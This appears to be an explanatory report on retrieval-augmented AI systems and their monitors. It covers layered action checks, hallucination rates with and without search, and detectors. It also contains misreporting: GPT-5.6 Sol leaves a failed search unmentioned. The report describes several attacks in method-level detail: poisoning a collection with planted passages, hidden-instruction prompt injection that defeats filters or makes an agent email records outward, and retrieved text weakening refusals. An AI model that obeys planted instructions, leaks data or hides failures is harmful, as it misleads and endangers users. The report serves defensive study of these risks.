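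A second layer may add most when it works by an entirely different method from the first. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on actions that agents propose, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

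The rules had an advantage because their developers had used some of the test cases to write or correct them. On cases the developers had not used, the rules missed 53%, and their misses overlapped more with the judges' misses.

Yang's results also show that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. An operator choosing another layer should therefore test it on cases that the existing layers miss. Yang did not include attackers who adapt, and someone who knew the fixed rules could write an action that matched none of them.

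## How much does retrieval reduce false statements?

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of late 2025 on difficult questions and found that web search cut unsupported claims by more than half for one model and by a quarter for the other. But in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), where medical experts checked the answers of two older models, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. A monitor can stop a bad answer, but retrieval can supply a fact that the main model lacks, provided the search finds the right text and the model uses it properly.

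### From documents to an answer

Suppose the pharmacist's hospital wants its assistant to answer from 5,000 pages of guidelines. Before anyone asks a question, software splits them into passages, often a few hundred words long. Short passages let the search return a single recommendation instead of a whole manual. But a split in the wrong place can separate a dosing table from the heading that limits it to patients with poor kidney function.

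An embedding model, which is a neural network that represents texts as numbers, then turns each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. Its training gives texts on the same subject similar vectors, even if they share few words. The system stores all these vectors. When the pharmacist asks a question, it turns the question into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

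similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is a passage's vector, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The dot has the same meaning as in the attention probe's formula. If the vectors had only two numbers each, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. The search keeps the k passages with the highest scores. A passage that resembles the question can score high even if it doesn't contain the answer.

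Many systems therefore add a reranker, a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. Scoring every passage in a large collection this way would take too long, so the reranker scores only the top hundred or so and passes on the best few. Like a cascade of monitors, this uses the check that takes more computation only on the cases most likely to need it.

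Finally, the software places the chosen passages in the main model's input, along with the question and usually an instruction to cite them. Lewis and colleagues, who introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, wrote the probability of an answer as a sum over the retrieved documents:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

In this formula x is the question, y is the answer, and the sum runs over the top k documents z. The first factor is the chance of retrieving a document, and the second is the chance that the model gives the answer after reading it. Suppose the retriever gives the current guideline a probability of 0.7 and an outdated one 0.3. If the model names the right drug with probability 0.9 after reading the current guideline and 0.2 after reading the old one, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. Most systems today put all the passages into one input instead of calculating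 this sum, so the main model has to distinguish good passages from bad ones.

In the basic design, the search runs once, before the model starts to write. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of newer designs, that the results then depend entirely on the user's first wording, and the model cannot search again for missing information. This is especially a problem when the model needs one fact to look up the next. For example, the pharmacist's assistant may have to find out how the guideline classifies a patient's kidney function before it can search for the dose. Newer systems let the main model decide when to search and let it rewrite its query after each result.

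### How often the search has to succeed

Extra text can mislead a model as well as help it. Imagine a model that answers 55% of questions correctly alone, 90% with useful passages and 30% with misleading ones. If useful passages arrive for a share u of the questions, then

accuracy with retrieval = u × 0.90 + (1 − u) × 0.30

If u is 80%, accuracy is 78%, and retrieval removes about half of the errors. If u is 40%, accuracy is 54%, slightly worse than the model alone. Retrieval breaks even when u is (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 42%.

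The drop from 55% to 54% is the net result of two much larger changes. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the model alone would do equally well on those that get useful passages and those that don't. Retrieval adds 140 correct answers on the 400 questions with useful passages (from 220 to 360) and loses 150 on the other 600 (from 330 to 180).

The more accurate the main model is on its own, the more often retrieval has to find useful passages to improve on it. If the model alone is right 85% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, retrieval breaks even when it finds useful passages for about 92% of questions. A better model may also be harder to mislead, which would lower the break-even point. If misleading passages lower its accuracy only to 75%, the break-even point is 67%. An operator who upgrades the main model should therefore test the retriever again, even if the retriever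 hasn't changed.

### A medical test of every stage

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check the retrieved passages, the models' use of them and the answers, whereas most studies of retrieval in medicine check only the final answer. Half of the 200 questions came from patients who had written to an online consultation service, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The retriever, a popular one for medicine called MedCPT, searched research articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and supplied 16 passages per question.

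The experts compared each passage with a list of statements that a correct answer must contain, and counted it as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was. All 16 passages together supported only 33% of the required statements. The search did worse on exam questions than on patients' questions, which the researchers attribute to the many details in a case description.

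The models were also poor at picking out the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama 28%, and more than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. Llama took 38% of its references from memory instead of the passages. The researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of those references.

The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. For Llama, the share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of two answers. When the experts judged each statement separately, the share of correct statements fell by less than two percentage points for both models. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct, so the results are stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

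This seems odd, because 69% of the questions came with at least one relevant passage, well above the break-even point in the invented example. But that example gives each question either useful passages or misleading ones, while questions in the medical test got a mix, with more than three irrelevant passages for every relevant one.

Retrieval did help when the search found a supporting passage and the model cited it. The researchers grouped the required statements by whether each of these steps had succeeded, and the table gives the share of statements in each group that the answers covered.

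| Supporting passage | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not found | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The last row contains about two-thirds of the required statements, so the losses there outweigh the gains in the first row. Among statements for which the search found no support, Llama often left out ones it had included without retrieval. Irrelevant passages seem to have made it less likely to use information from its training.

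Both models date from 2024, and the retriever searched once for each question. Current models that search the web repeatedly may do considerably better, but the study is unusual in showing where the benefit was lost.

### Legal tools in 2024 and web search in 2026

Companies that sell legal research tools made strong early claims for retrieval. In 2023, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, then tested its tool and two from Thomson Reuters in a preregistered study. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was less often than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped, but the error rates were far higher than advertised. The results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the products on sale today.

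Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions in HalluHard from that study and added questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, a language model playing the user asks a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge built on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims, fetches the full text of the sources and checks whether each reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

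Answers about programming rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for software packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination. The published averages combine these per-answer rates with per-claim rates. The averages below cover only the three subjects scored by claim.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | GPT-5.2-thinking, search on |
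|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of these three | 71.5% | 30.6% | 60.9% | 45.7% |
| Programming (share of answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced both models' false statements about research papers and medical guidelines. It reduced them only for Opus in law and only for GPT-5.2 in programming. The small increases for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming could easily be due to chance.

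The 33% for Opus in law matches the worst result for the 2024 tools, but the two numbers measure different things. HalluHard counts individual claims over three answers, while the earlier study reported how often a tool hallucinated. HalluHard also can't show whether the legal products have improved, because it tested general models with ordinary web search.

The rates in the table also overstate how often the models say something false, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. With search off, a model has to remember both the claim and a source that supports it, and remembering the source is hard even when the claim is correct. Part of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations, which are still valuable to a lawyer or doctor who needs to check an answer.

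Fan and colleagues made the questions difficult because models with search already get nearly everything right on easier tests. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room to improve. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right without search. The models differ, so search doesn't account for the whole gap, but it clearly helps most with short facts published online.

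Developers provide few direct comparisons of their own. According to press coverage of the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI found incorrect information in 10.9% of answers with browsing off and 5.8% with it on, a reduction of roughly half. These figures are shares of whole answers to questions OpenAI selected, so they do not contradict the much higher rates in HalluHard.

For newer models, even this comparison is hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the section on hallucinations does not compare results with and without search. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested that model's factual knowledge without web search. On one multilingual test, its responses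 were wrong for 12.1% of questions and expressed uncertainty for 55.2%. Search might turn many of those abstentions into answers, but this test does not show how many would be right.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models from memory in one part and with a search tool in another, but the two parts ask different questions, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. A low score from memory may also partly reflect questions the model declined to answer.

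### Why errors remain after a search

Even when the source documents are accurate and have not been poisoned, a model with retrieval can make errors for three reasons. The search may miss the right passage, the passage may lack something the answer needs, or the main model may ignore or misread the passage. Each problem needs a different fix, and a test that scores only final answers cannot show which one caused an error.

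In the medical study, one question was whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The retriever returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the rash. Failed searches were the largest problem in that study. The retriever found no supporting passage for about 67 in every 100 required statements, and for nearly 10 more it found one that the model did not cite.

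Replacing the retriever did little to fix this. Kim and colleagues tried a classic keyword search and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently better than MedCPT. Searching with a draft answer from the main model, instead of the question, worked better. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%. A draft answer probably resembles medical texts more closely than a question does. The improvement may be less reliable than it looks, though, because the team rated the relevance of these passages with its own software, whose ratings often differed from the experts'. A wrong draft could also lead the search towards evidence for the wrong answer.

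If a search fails completely, the model should at least say so. OpenAI tests this by making the search tool unavailable and giving models tasks that normally require it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem unmentioned ten times as often as Astra did. Users will probably trust an answer more if they believe it came from the web than if they know it is a guess from memory, so an unreported failure can be worse than having no search tool.

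Search sometimes finds the right document but not the relevant part. The models in HalluHard could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could therefore find a suitable paper without being able to read its details. On research questions, search reduced incorrect references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

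Much of the difference between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Opus cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited the papers themselves. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarise correctly, but a specialist might prefer the paper, so Opus's lower rate does not necessarily make its answers more useful.

A model can also make an unsupported claim because it misread the right text. HalluHard does not distinguish these errors from errors caused by missing text. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but the SimpleQA paper stresses that answers should not change over time. The model could have made this mistake by reading only the title and summary, or by reading the whole paper carelessly.

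The medical study has clearer cases of misreading. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly treated a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. It called the level abnormal when its input included a retrieved passage giving an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to that patient. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models correctly described the length of the illness without retrieval, but described the length of the flu season when given retrieved passages about past epidemics.

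Irrelevant passages seem to mislead stronger models less. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the share fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

Kim and colleagues trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages before they reached the main model. The filter still made many mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.62. They combined it with the draft-answer search and tested the combined system on five sets of medical exam questions. On MedQA, ordinary retrieval had lowered Llama's accuracy however many passages it supplied, but the combined system raised accuracy from 67.2% to as much as 76.2%. On MedMCQA, the combined system raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to 64.8%, although ordinary retrieval had already raised it to 62.0%.

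GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on the two hardest sets. It gained nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval, as the break-even calculation would predict for a model with little left to gain. All these gains use whichever number of passages worked best on the test questions themselves, so gains on new questions will probably be somewhat smaller.

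One part of FACTS gives the model the right document, which rules out search as a cause of error. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Incomplete answers may also lower the score, so these numbers do not mean that about a third of the statements were false. But they suggest that models in late 2025 often failed to properly use a document they were given.

A mistake in one answer can also carry over into the next, because the main model's input includes the earlier conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, depending on the model and subject. A new search adds better text to the input but does not remove the old error.

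## What new failures does retrieval bring?

Retrieval lets anyone who can write to the documents influence the main model's answers. It can also weaken the model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with the documents. The strongest defence against tampering, CaMeL, kept the attack success rate below 2% in a recent test, but it made the assistant fail at many ordinary tasks.

Tampering works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. When the pharmacist's assistant looks up a dose, its input contains the hospital's instructions, the pharmacist's question and the retrieved passages. Software can label the passages as reference material, but the labels are also tokens, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares this to SQL injection,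 an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the text separately from the command, but Willison writes that no similarly reliable method exists inside a language model.

### False documents planted in the collection

To succeed, a planted document must rank among the k passages that the search returns and lead the main model to the attacker's answer. A large collection offers little protection, because the main model reads only those k passages. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five planted texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. If the search returns five passages, the planted texts can fill all five places. Comparing the passages would then not reveal the attack, because they would all agree.

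The attackers in that test chose their questions in advance, so the result does not show that five texts can corrupt a whole collection. The main models tested are also at least two years old. Newer models may be less likely to accept a passage that contradicts their training data. But retrieval is most useful for facts that were missing from that data, and for those facts the model has nothing to check the passage against.

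One planted document can affect everyone who asks the question until somebody removes it. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers can also plant false images, or programming documentation that leads a model to write unsafe code. An agent may also save the falsehood in its memory. Mishra and colleagues' survey of newer retrieval designs lists the poisoning of an agent's stored memory among the main risks.

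Some defences filter the retrieved passages before the main model reads them. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that looks for passages that match the question suspiciously closely, since legitimate documents usually cover a subject more broadly. Such a filter could wrongly remove a legitimate page of frequently asked questions, and an attacker who knew about it could write broader texts to avoid it. A hospital can more simply let only a few people change the guidelines that its assistant searches, but this isn't possible for an assistant that searches the open web.

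### Instructions hidden in documents

A document can also contain instructions to the main model. This attack is usually called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is not the user and never talks to the model. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot might give a wrong answer, while an agent with access to a bank account might pay the attacker.

The simplest defence is a monitor that reads each document first and removes anything that looks like an instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these filters on agents that handled banking, workplace messages and travel, using 389 attack cases and 57 harmless tasks. It first used a fixed attack, then one that a language model revised based on whether earlier versions had succeeded. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

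| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| PIGuard (text filter) | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| ProtectAI (text filter) | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| DataFilter (text filter) | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26% |

PIGuard seemed to work perfectly until it was tested against an adapted attack. Two of the filters also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. The adapted attack was fairly weak, because the attacker had only six rounds to revise it and knew nothing about the defence except whether each attempt worked. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues (2026) in which attackers with full knowledge of each defence raised their success rate above 90% against many published defences.

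Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In these cases the adapted attack got past PIGuard 13 times out of 24 (54%), compared with 17% of the time when the user had specified the whole task. Users expect a to-do list to contain instructions, so a filter has little basis for telling an injected instruction from a legitimate one.

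### How CaMeL separates orders from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023 rather than trying to recognise malicious text. In Willison's design, one language model plans the work and never sees the documents, while a second reads the documents but can't use tools.

Suppose the pharmacist asks the assistant to email a dosing table to the doctor named in today's handover notes. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

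1. The planning model reads only the pharmacist's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the doctor's address, fetch the table, send it.
2. The second model reads the notes and returns an address.
3. The software that runs the program tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the notes inherits their tags.
4. Before each action, the software checks the tags against a security policy. Because the address came from the notes, a policy might block the email or ask the pharmacist to approve it.

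Willison's design lacked the last two steps. It kept an instruction hidden in the notes from making the assistant delete files, but the instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the table there.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the agent's actions always stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. A document can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. If the user asks the agent to book a hotel rated above 4, a false rating can still trigger the booking, but it can't make the agent transfer money. This holds however the attacker words the text, whereas a filter has to recognise each new wording. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security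 measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

The guarantee covers the choice of actions. The safety of the data in those actions depends on the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that if the policies require approval too often, users may start approving everything without reading it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that features of this language make it hard to prove strong guarantees about information flow.

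CaMeL also can't correct false information in the documents an assistant reads. In tests by Ma and colleagues, up to 1.8% of attacks succeeded against it, depending on the main model. All of these were in the travel tasks, perhaps because the assistant has to rely on what it reads to recommend a hotel.

### The tasks that CaMeL loses

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before the system reads any documents. It therefore needs each tool's output format in advance, and it can't change the plan if the results are unexpected. A request to do everything on a to-do list is especially difficult because the actions have to come from the list, and CaMeL prevents documents from choosing actions.

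With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the main model, CaMeL reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 40 of 57 to 23. Only 7 of the 389 adapted attacks succeeded without any defence, and 2 succeeded with CaMeL. On these numbers alone, few operators would accept losing 17 tasks to prevent five attacks. CaMeL is easier to justify against better attackers, who could probably find wordings that fool the unprotected model, because its guarantee does not depend on the wording.

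Other tests found similar losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, let 4 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Its developers tested both systems and had to adapt CaMeL to the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a result that favours text filters. On a set of newly generated attacks, 17.5% succeeded with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The percentages suggest that the set had about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks, but the difference in tasks completed is far too large to be due to chance.

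CaMeL lowers the success rate less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial tasks that an agent divides among four specialised agents, after adding a description of every tool's output format. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Restricting what an agent may do, without separating the models, can lower the success rate even less. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a controller called Progent lowered it by at most 7 points, although adapted attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 7.7% of cases.

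For now, CaMeL suits an agent that can do serious damage and whose tasks follow a predictable pattern. The pharmacist's assistant may be one, since it places orders from a fixed set of guidelines. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers with a similar position. They recommend designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and consider the added security worth that limit.

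### How private documents get out

A retriever returns whatever resembles the question. If a hospital puts staff records and guidelines into the same collection, a question about sick leave might bring a colleague's medical history into the main model's input. Telling the model to keep such records secret is weak protection, because the instruction and the record are in the same stream of text. Having the software check what the user may read before it searches is safer, because forbidden passages then never reach the model.

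Attackers may also learn whether a particular document is in the collection without reading it. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) cites work on such attacks by Anderson and colleagues (2024). If the collection belonged to an addiction clinic, revealing that it held a file on someone would by itself breach that person's privacy.

Hidden instructions can make an assistant send out documents that the user is allowed to read, so checking the user's permissions does not prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with invented data about job applicants. A user asked the assistant to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. One agent fetched the records, a second summarised them and a third sent the message. An instruction hidden in the database made the third agent also email the summary to an outside address.

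All three agents ran CaMeL, but without any policies about data. The first two correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the second agent put its summary into its request to the third, and the third agent trusted requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted text and the agents are free to pass on what they find.

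The proposed remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything derived from a document out of the instruction channel. The data also keeps its tags, so policies about who may read it still apply. Across five models, attacks in a set of everyday office, banking and travel tasks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so the test can't show any benefit for that model.

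A separate test checked whether hidden text in public data could make an agent open a private database. CaMeL prevented this in all five trials, and the agent still answered every harmless question correctly. But with only five trials, a defence that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

### Weaker refusals, even with safe documents

Retrieval can also make a main model answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse, even when no attacker has tampered with the collection. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the text classifier in Karne's study, judged the answers, and the table gives the share it labelled unsafe. The table splits the retrieval results by whether all five paragraphs were safe.

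| Main model | No retrieval | Retrieval, all paragraphs safe | Retrieval, an unsafe paragraph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
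| Mistral-7B V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs did more damage, but they were rare. Only 5.3% of the questions retrieved one. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The first term contributes about 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, so roughly four-fifths of this model's unsafe answers came when the paragraphs it was given were safe. Safe documents alone made most of the models in this test less safe. Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions when it had documents, so it was probably bad at using them.

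An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned a paragraph about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful knowledge from its own training, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising documents is too different from safety training, which mostly consists of plain questions.

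The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The instruction to answer from the documents was also new, so it may have caused some of the change. In addition, An and colleagues counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two automatic judges agreed, so some of the paragraphs counted as safe may have contained harmful information.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these causes more carefully. They chose the documents themselves and put 346 harmful questions to five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested each model with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same subject that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents.

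All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 6% of the questions correctly with no documents and 41% when given a document containing the answer. Documents that were only on the same subject clearly increased harmful answers for Qwen and slightly increased them for Phi-4, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. Every model was safest with unrelated documents, partly because the models often replied that the documents did not contain the answer, which is a failure to find information and not really a refusal.

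These results confirm that retrieval can undermine refusals, but suggest that safe documents alone do so only in some models. They also count against a claim in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) that the mere presence of retrieved text causes the problem, since unrelated text made the models safer. That study did find that safety was not restored by a much more accurate search, which found 50% of the relevant documents instead of 17%. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) supports the second pattern that An and colleagues saw, because in its tests of agents that search the web, the harmful content came from the model, not the page.

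Even Qwen's extra harmful answers may not have helped an attacker much, because documents on the same subject raised its share of correct answers only from 15.9% to 17.3%.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models, because asking the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service. The newer evidence therefore comes mainly from small open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed sharply in the older study, so results depend heavily on the model. An operator should repeat the refusal tests with the retriever attached. Developers could also include retrieved documents in safety training, as An and colleagues propose. A monitor on the finished answer should also help, since it can catch harmful content from either the documents or the model, but neither study measured how much.

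Retrieval can also make an attack harder. Most jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed when An and colleagues tried them with documents in the input.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation suggests that a claim can be checked, so many readers will trust the claim without checking it. A quick search exposes a source the model has invented, but to discover that a real source does not support the claim, the reader has to open it and find the relevant part.

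Retrieval is much better at removing incorrect references than at removing correct references that do not support the claim. In HalluHard's questions about research papers, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share that failed either check, for the reference or for its support, fell from 75.3% to 52.6%. Subtracting the incorrect references leaves the claims whose reference is correct but does not support them, and their share hardly changed, from 47.2% to 46.2%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives a fall from 45.4% to 22.6%, so search can reduce these mistakes, but more than a fifth of the claims still had a misleading citation.

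A reader who checks only that the sources exist would therefore find GPT-5.2 much more reliable with search, but would still be misled by nearly half of its claims about research papers. The citations for those claims do not support them, though some of the claims may be true.

Developers can make checking easier by having the main model copy the sentence it relies on and show it beside the claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the sentence appears in the source, which rules out invented quotations. A person or another monitor still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim.

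## Can a monitor tell when an answer is false or unsupported?

Monitors can find many false or unsupported statements, but they miss too many for anyone to trust what they let through. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the best probe found about 70% of the invented names, dates and references in long answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a detector that compares whole answers with their sources. It caught 78% of the answers that contained an unsupported statement and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

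### Three signals

Suppose the pharmacist's assistant says the guideline recommends a five-day course of an antiviral. A monitor can look for disagreement among repeated answers, conflict between the answer and its sources, or signs of uncertainty in the model's activations.

If the assistant answers the same question ten times and its answers vary between five, seven and ten days, it is probably guessing. Disagreement between answers is therefore a sign of guessing, and it helps identify false answers only to the extent that guesses tend to be wrong.

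A monitor can detect an unsupported answer by comparing it with the retrieved passage. The passage may give a different length for the course, such as ten days, or no length. Alansari and Luqman call the first error intrinsic, because it contradicts the source, and the second extrinsic, because it adds something that the source doesn't contain. An extrinsic statement may still be true, and a false statement passes the check if it matches an outdated guideline or a passage that an attacker planted.

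What a probe detects depends on the labels in its training data. Developers can train it on true and false statements, or on supported and unsupported ones. Either way, its only input is the model's activations, so it can miss a falsehood that the model processes the same way as a fact.

### Ten answers to the same question

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

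Comparing the wording of the answers would raise false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but mean the same. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead, in three steps:

1. The main model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
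3. Software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the main model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.7 × 0.36, 0.2 × 1.61 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The score for ten answers can range from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30 nats, when they all have different meanings. It doesn't show which group is right, since it would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong and the two were right.

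Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models from 2023. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy based on wording and a classifier trained on the models' activations. The classifier did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

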